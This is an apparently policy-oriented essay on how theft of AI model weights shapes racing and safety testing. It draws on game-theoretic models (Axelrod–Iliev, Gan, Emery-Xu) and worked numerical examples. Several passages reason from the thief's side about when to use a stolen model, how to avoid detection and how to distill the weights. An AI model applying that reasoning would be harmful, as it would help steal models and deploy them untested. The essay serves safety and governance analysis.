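- w, the discount, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.
- V is the value of holding a working asset before the stakes are known.

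If the attacker uses the asset now, it gains s and has a probability S of still holding something worth V next year. The total is s + wSV. If it waits, it gains nothing now and has a probability P of holding the asset next year, which is worth wPV. The attacker has no preference when the two are equal:

s + wSV = wPV, so the threshold is T = wV(P − S).

The attacker should use the asset when the stakes are above T and wait when they are below it. The value V in turn depends on how choosy the attacker is. If p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year and G is the average gain when they do, then

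V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are set by a roll from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the asset halves its chance of survival. If P is 0.8, S is 0.4. The best policy is to use the asset on a roll of 3 or more, which gives a V of 5.77. The threshold is 0.9 × 5.77 × 0.4, or about 2.1, so the attacker waits on a 1 or a 2.

Now suppose the enemy starts fixing its software faster and P falls to 0.3, which makes S 0.15. Under the best policy, V is about 4.05, and the threshold drops to 0.9 × 4.05 × 0.15, or about 0.5. The attacker should use the asset at once, even on a roll of 1, because it will probably not survive until a better occasion.

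Axelrod and Iliev compare this reasoning with several real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four previously unknown flaws. It probably had low persistence, because a fix for any of those flaws could have weakened it. Its designers also hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the formula, early use is best for such an asset, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could.

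Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco is closer to an untested deployment. The program spread to 30,000 workstations, but it contained mistakes that suggested hasty preparation, and the company cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

States do not always follow the formula. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth metals during a dispute with Japan over the captain of a fishing trawler. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports at the time, and this leverage might have lasted for years if China had not used it. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. According to the formula, China should have waited for a more important dispute. These case studies also rely on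 estimates of P and S made after the event, so they illustrate the reasoning better than they test it.

Unlike using a secret way into a computer, running a stolen AI model does not use it up. If the thief uses the model privately and nobody finds out, the chance of still having a useful model afterwards (S) equals the chance if the thief had not used it (P). The threshold is then zero, and the thief gains nothing by saving the model for a better occasion. Public use is riskier because the victim might recognise the model and respond, which makes S lower than P and gives the thief some reason to wait.

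The formula also leaves out accidents. Every roll of the die brings a gain, whereas an untested model may do its user more harm than good. If the expected harm from accidents in private use is c, the thief should use the model when s is greater than c, and should test it first if the reduction in c is worth more than the months of use lost to testing. The formula explains why the thief would not save a model for later, but it does not show that skipping the tests is sensible.

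Persistence is also an awkward measure for a stolen model, because it depends only on whether the attacker's way in still works. The model loses value gradually and may still be useful for some work long after it has lost its competitive advantage.

### Patches, new releases and discovery

The thief's deadline is probably shortest if it wants the model for hacking. In 2014 a secret flaw could last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite research showing that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. AI has made searching for flaws much faster, as shown by the security fixes Firefox's developers made with Mythos Preview. The victim can also run the same model on the same software and find many of the same flaws as the thief.

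Axelrod and Iliev predicted the general effect before AI could find software flaws. More searching makes it more likely that someone else will find and report a given flaw. The flaw is then less likely to remain usable, so whoever holds it should use it sooner. The thief may have some time even after a defender finds the flaw, since one older study found that about 30% of published flaws remained unpatched a month later. Even so, the thief could lose many of the flaws it had hoped to exploit if it spent three months on safety tests.

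Developers release models at intervals, so the victim's next model could also make the copy obsolete in a single step, which average rates of progress don't show. In the scenario of companies X and Y, the victim, X, needs four months to train a significantly better model. If the thief, Y, spends three of those months testing, it has one month to use the copy before X moves ahead. Y would still have the old model after that, but anything that depended on matching X would become harder.

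The risk of discovery can either hasten or delay the thief's use of the model. If an informer might reveal the theft whatever the thief does, P is lower in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, and waiting is dangerous because the victim could warn potential targets or even sabotage the thief's data centres. If the theft is likely to come to light only when the thief uses the model openly, S is lower and the thief has a reason to hold back. A thief that fears both might use the model quickly in secret and delay any public release, so outside testers could not see the first use.

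### What the thief could do with the model

The pressure to skip tests depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. The thief could release it to the public, give it to government agencies, use it for AI research or distill it into a model of its own.

A public release has a short deadline because customers compare the product with the best alternatives. If free models catch up within three or four months, a thief that spends three months testing has a month at most to sell something better. A public release also risks revealing the theft, because the victim can use a secret phrase to look for a copy and the victim's customers may recognise the model's style. The thief may therefore decide not to release the original. If it does release the model, it would be safest to change it enough to disguise it, and those changes would also need testing.

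Governments could use a stolen model for jobs with very different deadlines. A model that sorts documents or translates intercepted messages remains useful when a better one appears, so an agency could spend months testing it without losing much. An agency planning a cyberattack may have only weeks before someone patches the flaws it means to use. Military planners in a crisis would also be in a hurry, but the crisis would set that deadline whichever model they used. Secrecy makes careful testing less likely in every case, because independent evaluators cannot examine a model whose existence the agency denies.

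The strongest reason for haste is probably internal research, because the gains carry over into the thief's next model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without chips becoming a serious bottleneck, though they still might. If the stolen model also doubled the thief's speed, the thief could do as much research in seven months as it would have done in 14 without the model. If it used the first three of those months for tests while its staff worked at their old pace, it would do only 11 months' worth.

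A thief with fewer chips would probably gain less than this, but even a smaller gain would be tempting, and nobody outside would see that the thief had skipped the tests. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successor, which would take up roughly 30% to 40% of a seven-month window. The thief could lose less time by giving the model narrow jobs at first, such as writing code for staff to review, while other staff tested it. However, a misaligned model could still do damage during this internal use.

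Distilling the stolen model into one of its own would give the thief more time, because its researchers could test the stolen model during the weeks of training. Since the thief holds the weights, it would not need the thousands of customer accounts that ordinary distillation campaigns use, and the victim could not block the distillation or alter the stolen model's answers. The researchers would understand the new model better than the stolen one, could make it small enough to run on fewer chips, and could keep building on it after the original became outdated.

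The new model would still need its own tests. Training on the stolen model's answers could pass on some of that model's faults, and the thief might add new ones. The thief might also decide that training had delayed it enough and deploy the new model immediately. Even so, a thief that mainly wants to improve its own models or do routine government work has more time for testing than one that wants to hack a rival next month. An agreement to limit the stolen copy to those two uses would reduce the pressure to hurry, if anyone could check that the thief was complying.

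### Whether the thief could steal again

A thief that expected to steal the victim's next model as well might seem to have less reason to deploy this one quickly, because if it missed the months when one copy was most useful, it could wait for another. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, is a useful test of this idea. In it, China steals a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company but does not steal its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4.

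One of the scenario's writers later said in an online discussion that the decision not to include a second theft had been a toss-up. They left it out mainly because the company and the US government could quickly make another theft slower and more difficult, and because China was only two to three months behind through 2027, so it had less to gain. In the scenario, the company closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so copying out Agent-3, which fills about ten terabytes, would take more than three months.

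A reviewer of a draft thought that China would probably have stolen again. Developers were moving towards smaller models, and better compression might shrink the file further. That would make limits on uploads less effective, because a file half the size takes half as long to copy at the same speed. The reviewer still considered a single theft plausible. Both views are guesses about a fictional company, but a second theft would depend on the size of the file, the speed of the remaining connections and how far behind the thief was.

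A thief that could steal again would not necessarily slow down, because it would lose less by using up an asset it might be able to replace. In Axelrod and Iliev's die example, with P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, suppose that an attacker that loses its asset has a 50% chance of replacing it by the following year. Its chance of having a working asset next year rises to 0.9 if it waits and to 0.7 if it uses the asset now, so the gap between the two chances shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. V rises to about 9.8, but the threshold still falls from 2.1 to 1.8, so the attacker acts on a roll of 2 instead of waiting for a 3.

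A second theft would also shorten the useful life of the first copy. A thief that expects to steal a better model in four months has only four months to benefit from the first, even if its own researchers would have needed seven to match it. Three months of testing would then take up 75% of the copy's useful life instead of 43%. The thief might skip a generation and test only the next model, but it would face the same choice when that model arrived.

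A thief that hopes to steal again has a reason to avoid conspicuous use of the first copy. If it releases that copy or uses it in an obvious attack, the victim will probably search for the breach and tighten security. The thief might therefore delay a public release, and could use the time for testing. The hope of a second theft does little to slow internal research, which the thief can do without alerting anyone.

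The thief also cannot count on many more chances to steal a model. The AI 2027 discussion mentions only three main models before the fictional company achieves strong security in December 2027, and the reviewer stressed that operations lasting months could happen only a few times before AI became very powerful. If the thief is four to seven months behind and copying the file takes three months, one to four months of advantage will remain when the copy is complete. Three months of testing would then leave at most one month, and possibly none.

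## How the two pressures reinforce each other

When the victim shortens its testing, its next model comes out sooner and the stolen copy goes out of date sooner. The thief then has less time to use the copy and more reason to skip its own tests. The victim has a reason to cut its testing again if it sees the thief deploy early or expects it to. Bova and colleagues describe this race to the bottom among AI firms in general, but a theft links the two sides' decisions more directly because the victim's next release often makes the stolen copy obsolete.

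Suppose company Y has a stolen copy of company X's model. X needs 17 weeks to train its next model and plans to test it for 12, so Y has 29 weeks before X deploys something better. If Y tests its copy for 8 weeks, it can use it for the other 21. X then learns of the theft and cuts its tests by 4 weeks, which leaves Y only 17 weeks of use. Y can regain some of those weeks by testing less, which gives its researchers more time to make progress with the copy before X's next model appears. X's managers may respond by cutting their tests again.

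In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a simplified race game took risks partly because they feared falling behind and partly in response to their opponent's actions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the theft by itself leads the victim to cut 4 of its 12 weeks of testing and the thief to cut 2 of its 8. Each week the thief cuts then costs the victim another half a week, and each week the victim cuts costs the thief 0.6 of a week. If v is the victim's total cut and t is the thief's, then

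v = 4 + 0.5t and t = 2 + 0.6v.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v = 5 + 0.3v, so v is 5/0.7, or about 7.1 weeks, and t is about 6.3 weeks. The table shows how the two sides reach these values if they take turns, with the thief responding first in each round.

| Stage | Victim's remaining testing (weeks) | Thief's remaining testing (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 12 | 8 |
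| After the direct effect of the theft | 8 | 6 |
| After one round of responses | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| After two rounds | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| After three rounds | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Final level | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The theft directly reduces the two sides' combined testing time by 6 weeks. By the end, they have lost a combined 13.4 weeks.

More generally, let a be the number of weeks the victim cuts for each week the thief cuts, and b the number of weeks the thief cuts for each week the victim cuts. If the direct effects are v₀ and t₀, the totals are

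v = (v₀ + at₀)/(1 − ab) and t = (t₀ + bv₀)/(1 − ab).

The multiplier is 1/(1 − ab), which here is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. If the victim cut one more week of testing for some unrelated reason, it would end up losing 1.43 weeks and the thief would lose 0.86. The multiplier also applies to increases, so if the victim could commit to one more week of testing, it would gain 1.43 weeks and the thief would gain 0.86.

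The cuts shrink with each round when ab is less than 1. When ab is 1 or more, they continue until at least one side has no testing left to cut. If a were 1 and b were 1.2, for example, the thief would stop testing in the second round, and the victim would then stop too. Testing can also run out when ab is below 1 if the schedules are short enough. With a and b both at 0.8, the thief would drop all its tests and the victim would keep only 1.6 weeks of testing.

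A response of 0.6 is plausible for a thief with a short deadline. Suppose the thief plans 8 weeks of tests and always spends the same share of the copy's useful life on testing. If the copy stays useful for about 13 weeks, roughly the time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match a closed American model, the thief will cut about 0.6 of a week of testing for each week the victim takes off that life. If the copy stays useful for seven months, the thief will cut only about 0.26 of a week. The victim would then end up with 6.2 weeks of testing and the thief with 4.5.

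Real responses probably aren't linear. Managers may readily cut duplicated or low-priority tests but then resist further cuts, because some of the remaining tests show whether the model works at all. They may also drop a two-week programme entirely if they decide it is too short to find and fix anything serious. In that case, the schedules could hold steady for a while and then collapse.

### What each side does not know

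Neither side would publish its test schedule, so each would have to respond to its own estimate of what the other was doing rather than strictly taking turns. Each would also be missing different information.

The victim may not know what the thief took. Investigators might find that someone had copied several terabytes out of a data centre, but not know whether the files included the training code or an early version of the next model. Even if they knew, they could not see how many chips were running the copy, or whether the thief was using it for hacking, for research or not at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is stronger.

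The thief can run the stolen model on any task, so it knows more about that model than most spies could learn. But it cannot examine the model's successor, and may learn little about it once the victim has tightened security. The thief's knowledge also becomes outdated as newer models appear.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, calculate how large a lead a developer could build in secret. In their model, two firms can develop at a safe speed, g, a fraction of full speed. Each sees the other's new capabilities only after a deployment lag of L months. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the safe speed is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work. After a theft, the thief would have to allow for such a lead in the victim's next model, and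 the victim would have to allow for hidden improvements to the stolen one.

The scenario of X and Y includes guesses about how much this ignorance matters. X thinks each of its steps towards superintelligence will take at least two months, but Y thinks they might take only one. Y thinks its own steps will take at least ten months each, but X thinks they might take only five. If each company prepares for the fastest progress it thinks the other could plausibly make, it prepares for progress twice as fast as the other company thinks plausible.

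Pessimistic assumptions can also be self-fulfilling. In the worked example, a victim that assumed the thief had dropped all 8 weeks of tests would cut 8 weeks of its own instead of 7.1. A thief that assumed the victim would drop all 12 weeks would want to cut 9.2, more than the 8 it has, so it would not test at all. The victim's guess would then be right, but the thief's would be wrong, because the victim would still be testing for four weeks. The thief might not find this out in time.

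The cuts could start without a theft. Suppose the victim wrongly believes a rival has its model and makes the same direct cut of 4 weeks. The rival has stolen nothing, so it makes no direct cut, but it sees the victim speed up and responds as before. The victim ends up losing 5.7 weeks of testing, and the rival loses 3.4 weeks.

Better information would prevent mistakes like these, but it would not always make the two sides more careful. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model a race in which a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. Competitors compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. Armstrong and colleagues' result that public knowledge makes a race more dangerous therefore holds only when a small lead is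 nearly decisive. Since a theft brings the two sides closer together, accurate information is more likely to alarm than calm them, unless the victim has far more chips.

Overestimating a rival is also dangerous, because it can lead a competitor to invest too much in speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the government's preference for speed partly to its uncertainty about Germany's progress.

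They also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because each side relies on the other to be careful. A thief could rely on the victim by assuming that it had already tested the model. That might be reasonable for a released model that the thief had left unchanged, but it would be a mistake for an unreleased model or one whose refusals the thief had trained away.

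A developer may react to a rival on very little evidence. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The episode does not involve safety testing, but it suggests that a company might change its plans long before investigators establish what a thief took.

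In Ding's own model, a developer finds evidence of a danger and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps people defend themselves and gives a rival a reason to be careful. But the rival may also infer that the developer is further ahead than expected, and speed up in response. The most advanced developers have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often.

After a theft, the victim could warn people about the stolen model without revealing much to the thief, which already has it. A warning about the model's successor would reveal more, so the victim might keep quiet about a danger it had found in the successor. The thief might then build a similar model without learning of the danger. This would be most harmful if the thief had cut the tests that might have found the danger.

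### Why an extra competitor makes the others faster

The worked example takes the strength of each side's response as given. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead derives developers' speed from what they stand to gain and lose. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Several equal developers each choose how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. Using more gets a developer to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research.

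A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. A developer that speeds up considers the danger to its own stake but ignores the danger to everyone else's, which Gan calls the hazard externality. With three equal developers, it bears a third of the loss. But it keeps the whole benefit of its speed, because it receives its profits earlier and is more likely to win commercial leadership.

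Developers in this race settle at a speed where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The terms are:

- V, the value of a month, is how much cumulative hazard falls when development takes one month longer. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, so 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.
- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a developer loses by receiving its profits a month later.
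- κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize.
- π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake.

A developer that takes a month longer gains V/N from making its own stake safer, but loses r from delayed profits and κ(N − 1)π/N from worse odds of winning the prize. It slows down as long as the gain is larger than the total loss. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by N gives the condition above.

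Gan's baseline has three developers, with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. At these values, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, so a developer will accept another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the three chose a single pace together, they would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.0025, because arriving together would leave their odds of winning unchanged.

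| Number of developers | Cut in cumulative hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Applying these results to a theft is an inference, because Gan does not discuss theft. If a theft added a third serious competitor to a race between two, each competitor would spend more than four times as much of its computing power on capability research, and takeoff would be almost ten months shorter. The chance of catastrophe would rise by 22 percentage points. A fourth competitor would add only another 6 points, mostly because the risk would already be so high.

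Gan describes the calibration as a scenario, so its figures should not be read as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The three-developer row is therefore an assumption, and only the other two rows are results of the model. If the chance of catastrophe in the three-developer race is 25%, the cut needed to justify a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If that chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race.

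The model also differs from a theft in several ways. It gives every developer the same computing power, whereas a thief may have much less. The thief was probably already a competitor, and strengthening an existing competitor should have a smaller effect than adding a new one. Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so the model covers developers leaving less time for safety but not developers cancelling tests.

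The table also assumes that an extra developer affects the risk only by making the others faster. After a theft, however, a second organisation could cause an accident with the same model. Gan gives another version of the formula in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. With the baseline numbers, the cut needed to justify a month's delay in this version is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. A fourth developer would make the others slightly slower, but the total risk would still rise because a catastrophe could start in one more place.

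A separate model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the general direction of this effect. In that model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool from safety towards speed and raises the risk. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Gan's version, in which each developer keeps its own computing power, is closer to a theft, because a thief brings its own chips and does not divide up the victim's.

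Gan also works out when one developer's speed makes another go faster, the response that a and b represent in the worked example. When a rival speeds up, a developer is less likely to win the prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe and becomes more willing to take risks. But if its chance of winning is already small, another month's head start improves that chance only slightly, so it has less reason to hurry.

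Among N equal developers, the willingness to take risks is the stronger effect when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer has at stake apart from it. When one developer speeds up, the others then do too. With two developers the threshold is zero, so this always happens. With three it is 3, the ratio in Gan's baseline, and at that ratio a small change in one developer's speed has no effect on the others. With four it is 8, so at a ratio of 3 the others would slow down slightly in response to a faster rival if they were free to adjust. If this carries over to a theft, the victim and the thief would push each other to speed up most when they were the only two serious competitors.

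### When the effect is weak

The victim has little reason to respond to a thief without enough chips. If the victim cut only a tenth of a week of testing for each week the thief cut, the victim in the worked example would keep 7.5 weeks of testing, barely less than the 8 it would keep under the direct effect alone. A small stock of chips would still be enough for hacking, which the victim might fear more than commercial competition. But shortening the tests on its next model would do little to stop an attack with the stolen one. Helping software makers find and patch flaws before the thief can exploit them would be more useful.

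The thief has little reason to respond to the victim when competition from other developers already determines how fast it must move. If a third company will release a better model in ten weeks, the copy will lose its advantage then, whatever the victim does. If b is zero, the thief would keep 6 weeks of testing and the victim would keep 7.

The victim may also have already cut its tests because of those other competitors. A developer that tests for less than a week, as OpenAI reportedly did with some models in 2025, has almost no testing time left to cut after a theft. In Gan's main calibration, adding a fifth developer doesn't change the pace, because the first four already use the maximum 95% of their computing power for capability research. A theft does less additional damage in such a crowded race because competition has already done most of it.

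If the victim never discovers the theft, it does not respond. In the worked example, the victim would keep its 12 weeks of testing, and the thief would make only its direct cut of 2 weeks.

An undiscovered theft is also dangerous, however, because the victim would be planning around a lead it no longer had. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a country entering a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Similarly, a developer might begin a long safety programme believing that its rival was a year behind. If it discovered the theft six months later, it would learn that the thief had already been using its model for half a year. Its first cut to safety work might then be much larger than if it had discovered the theft immediately.

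## The argument that theft could slow the race

Some people who think about AI safety doubt that theft would make both sides hurry, and suspect that better protection for model weights could make a race worse. A developer gains less by rushing if a rival can steal the result. A rival that can examine the leader's model also doesn't have to fear an unknown one.

### Why a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it

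In *Hot Take*, Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a group willing to fund AGI as philanthropy would build it. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan places the real world between these extremes and suspects that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

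Theft makes winning less valuable and losing less harmful, because the loser soon has the same model as the winner. Suppose a developer values winning at 100 and losing at 0 if nobody steals the winner's model, but at 60 and 40 if the loser steals it. Sprinting raises the developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but adds accident risk equivalent to a loss of 8 on the same scale. Without theft, the sprint brings a gain of 20% of 100, or 20, which is well above the loss of 8. If theft is certain, winning is worth only 20 more than losing, so the gain is 20% of 20, or 4, and the developer should not sprint.

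The gain is 0.2 × (100 − 80q), where q is the chance of theft. This equals the cost of 8 when q is 0.75, so this developer holds back only if it thinks theft is at least 75% likely.

*Against racing to AGI* applies similar reasoning to countries. The usual case for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival, but a small lead may not provide one. If AI advances through a series of capability levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country whose rivals can steal each new model is unlikely to get 15 levels ahead, so it has less to gain from racing. This holds only if the rivals are skilled enough to use and improve the models they steal.

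### Why seeing a rival's model might calm a race

The other argument comes from the online discussion that produced the scenario of companies X and Y. One participant compares AI models with nuclear warheads. Suppose two rivals are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be disastrous, each speeds up to guard against it. Each then sees the other speed up and speeds up further, although neither wants to. If they could count each other's warheads, or run each other's models, they would learn that they are equally matched.

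The earlier example of test schedules illustrates how much this fear could reduce testing. Suppose nobody has stolen anything, and each company would cut 8 weeks of testing if it knew it was behind. With a 30% chance of being behind, each cuts 2.4 weeks as a precaution. After they respond to each other's cuts at the same rates as before, they have lost a combined 10.6 of their 20 weeks.

The theft in that example reduced testing by 13.4 weeks, so it did more damage than the fear. But the thief might find the stolen model so reassuring that it no longer made its own direct cut of 2 weeks. The combined loss after the theft would then be 9.1 weeks, and the two companies would test slightly more than if the theft had never happened. The theft would do no net harm if the thief's direct cut fell to about 0.7 weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show that the calming effect could in principle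 be large enough to offset the theft's harm.

The argument works only if both rivals would rather slow down. Some evidence suggests that leading developers would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

In one model, two firms advance a dangerous technology until each stops for good. If its rival's technology stays fixed, a firm gains from continuing as long as another month of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the monthly risk of disaster. If a month of progress adds 3% to profits, the firm should stop when the risk reaches 3% a month. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow.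 If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may both keep racing until disaster because each expects the other to continue.

However, when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, quicker detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. A stolen model is a poor substitute for this kind of detection because it shows the thief how capable the victim's model was on the day of the theft, but not whether the victim has stopped training a successor.

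The historical evidence for the warhead comparison is mixed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An accurate count might have prevented some of the early American build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the real number, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

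In other cases, openness started a race or secrecy prevented one. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own, because they did not know how far its programme had advanced.

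Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gap and how much a small lead matters. In one version of their model, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and open knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy roughly when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Ding similarly notes that news of a rival's progress discourages a competitor only if the lead looks insurmountable. A thief that has just obtained the leader's weights has good reason to think it can catch up.

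Other participants in the online discussion objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Counting an enemy's warheads does not add any to one's own arsenal, but a thief that examines a stolen model also has a copy of it. If the model can do AI research, it speeds up the thief's work on the next one, whereas extra warheads do little to help a country build more. A country with several thousand warheads also gains almost nothing by adding to them, while a developer that stopped improving its model could fall dangerously behind. If each side has underestimated how close the other is to superintelligence, learning the truth would alarm them both.

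The participant who made the comparison agreed that it would be very worrying if more of the world's computing power could go into AI research with the best available model. But he expected chips to matter more than weights. In that case, a thief could have the same model and still be much further from superintelligence, which would make AI more like warheads.

The leader could instead let its rival use the model over the internet, which would show the rival what the model can do without handing over the weights. But the rival could not rule out that the leader had deliberately weakened the model or was withholding a better one.

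Letting some followers catch up may also reduce the shared risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. A capable and very hostile follower may gamble on an unsafe version because it is behind, so catching up lowers the shared risk. The risk rises if the follower is weak or only moderately hostile, because it would have held back while it was behind. On this account, a theft by a capable and very hostile rival could make the world safer. But followers in the paper's model catch up by gaining technical knowledge, and a thief can copy an AI's weights without learning how to make it safe.

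### What happens if every developer publishes its findings

Gan's result on voluntary publication is the strongest formal one in favour of sharing. In the race described earlier, three developers each accept another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%. If each publishes every capability finding immediately, all three work from the same knowledge and reach the end of the takeoff period together.

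Publication removes the contest for commercial leadership. One developer's extra research then brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so that developer gets no head start and its chance of winning the prize stays at one third. The term κ(N − 1)π, which measures the reward for getting ahead, therefore drops out of the formula. The cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay falls from 8.3% to Nr, or 0.75%.

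Publication also makes each developer weigh the whole hazard its research adds. Suppose one of the three does enough extra research to finish a month earlier on its own. If it keeps the findings private, it gets the full benefit of that month but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up together. If it publishes them, the shared arrival date moves forward by only a third of a month, so its benefit is a third as large too. The developer then compares benefit and hazard in the same proportion as the whole industry would. The required cut falls from 0.75% to r, or 0.25%, which is what the three would accept if they chose a single pace together.

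| Race among three developers | Cut in cumulative hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private findings, contest half as sensitive to a head start | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Private findings, no reward for a head start | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
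| All findings published at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The second row suggests that if developers merely expected theft to halve κ (the effect of each month's head start on their odds), the chance of catastrophe could fall by 26 percentage points without anyone publishing anything. Applying Gan's figures to theft is an inference. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the coordinated pace lowers it to 3.8%.

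Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal. Findings come out late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever the developers publish.

### How a theft differs from open publication

A theft usually gives the thief the victim's model but teaches the victim nothing about the thief's research. The thief's discoveries with the copy are private, so the thief gets the full benefit of working faster, and getting ahead is rewarded again. The victim's later research is also private.

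The information from a single theft soon goes out of date. Frequent thefts would be more like publication, even if each took a while. In Gan's calibration, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so if copying each new model took three months, the victim's odds would improve by only about 25%.

Unequal computing power is a bigger obstacle to this argument. The developers Gan describes finish together because they share all their progress, but a thief with fewer chips would fall behind again. In one of the earlier estimates for X and Y, even after the theft, X would reach superintelligence ten months before Y. By Gan's figures, that lead would roughly double X's odds. Both companies would therefore still gain by going faster, and Y would have to make up for having fewer chips, perhaps by skipping tests.

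Gan also assumes that everyone on the shared path has the same safety knowledge, which a thief that takes only the weights would lack.

A secret theft does not calm the victim, which still believes it has a lead worth defending. The warhead comparison also holds only if each side can see what the other has, and after a one-way theft only the thief can. The closest real equivalent to open publication would be two rivals that had similar numbers of chips, regularly stole from each other, and knew it.

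### Expected thefts and completed thefts

The claim that theft makes sprinting less attractive concerns thefts that a developer expects. Investors, at least, do not seem very discouraged by the prospect. Jordan points out that, by this reasoning, nobody should have invested much in AGI while states could steal the result, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build it. Jordan is similarly puzzled that companies invest in models and then give away the weights.

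A likely explanation is that theft takes away only part of a company's profit. The victim can sell its model before the thief has a copy, and it has the chips and customers to keep selling it afterwards. Suppose a company in the earlier example would value winning at 90 and losing at 10 even after a theft. Sprinting would then gain it 20% of the difference, or 16, which is more than the cost of 8 even if theft were certain. Developers have also kept building better models despite the copying that US agencies called systematic, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). But this evidence concerns companies and distillation. A government that wanted a military advantage might lose more from a theft, since the thief's army could use the model without needing customers.

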